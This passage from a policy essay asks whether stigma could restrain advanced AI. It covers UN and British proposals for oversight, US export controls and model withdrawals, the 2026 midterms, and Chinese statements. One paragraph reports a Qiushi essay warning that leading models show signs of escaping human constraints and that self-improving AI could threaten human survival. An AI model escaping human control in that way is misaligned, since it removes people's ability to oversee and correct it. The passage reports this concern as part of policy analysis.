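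The same is true of two later proposals. On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a global framework within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and disclosure of risks. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) had already reported that Britain wanted to take international AI norms to the G20 in 2027.

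Britain has chosen a useful audience in the G20, which includes both the United States and China. Its 2022 statement on nuclear threats shows that the group can agree on strong language. But Burnham has suggested that international principles should come before a British AI law, so for now Britain is asking others to accept rules that it has not imposed on its own developers. Britain may believe in the principles and also want the status that comes from leading the talks.

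### What Washington and Beijing have done

The United States briefly limited some of the most capable AI systems in 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the release of a new model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls this licensing in practice, although the government describes its testing scheme as voluntary.

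The government's June action cost Anthropic, an American company, sales, but security interest explains it better than stigma does. Chesterman attributes the government's new interest in checking models before release to worries about cybersecurity. The results of its tests are classified, and a government that wanted to shame developers would have more reason to publish them. The June action restricted who could use the models but did not stop Anthropic from building better ones.

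Export policy fits the same pattern. In January 2025 the Biden administration restricted exports of some advanced models' weights, the numbers a developer would need to copy those models. The Trump administration declined to enforce that rule but kept controls on advanced chips. These controls can slow China's progress in AI, while a stigma on building powerful systems would have to slow America's too.

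The midterm elections in November may matter more in the long run. Democrats won both houses of Congress after a campaign in which candidates of both parties talked about AI. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) reports that campaign groups favouring AI safety did well and the industry's groups did poorly, but that AI seems to have decided few votes outside some local races. Many of the complaints were about jobs, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills. These are mostly material harms, which Congress could address without limiting the most capable systems. The elections have not yet changed any laws, and a strong law would also need President Trump's signature.

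In November *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that leading models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that rapidly self-improving AI could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese publication. The same month, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards.

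Chinese leaders may be worried about their own survival, as Katzke and Futerman would expect, or they may want to look responsible while the United States refuses to sign declarations. They may also hope that foreign fear of AI will slow the country that is ahead, much as the Soviet Union proposed banning nuclear weapons while building its own. The essay is consistent with all three motives. Safety standards that delayed a Chinese company's best model would be stronger evidence of a change, though China might adopt them because of the danger rather than the stigma.

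### Which conditions AI meets

Of the six conditions under which stigma seems most likely to work, AI most clearly fails the requirement that the technology have only moderate value, because both governments expect much more from it. Grace suggests an exception, since a machine that would probably destroy its owner is worth less than nothing to them. Leaders who believed that about superintelligence would have no reason to want it. But then fear would be restraining them, and stigma would matter mainly if leaders still disagreed about the danger.

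Whether AI meets the condition about substitutes depends on what campaigners want to stop. No government has a good substitute for AI as a whole. Narrower systems might provide much of the commercial benefit people hope to get from superintelligence, but they would not reassure a general who expected the enemy to have superintelligence.

AI partly meets the condition that outsiders can see violations. Satellite images can show a large data centre, but not what its computers are doing. There is also no agreed line between permitted and forbidden work. A cap on computation would at least give inspectors something to measure, but governments would have to keep lowering it as methods improved.

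Domestic critics have some power in the United States, where they can vote, sue and refuse to work for AI companies. China's government faces no comparable opposition. It might still respond to its own scientists, as the Soviet leadership sometimes did, but that would be persuasion by insiders rather than public shaming.

The United States should in principle care about its critics, since Britain, Canada, Japan and several other allies signed the Paris Call. Terman and Voeten found that friendly critics like these are the most persuasive. But these allies also want access to American AI, and in Paris they asked for testing and information rather than a halt. China has less to lose by offending most of these countries.
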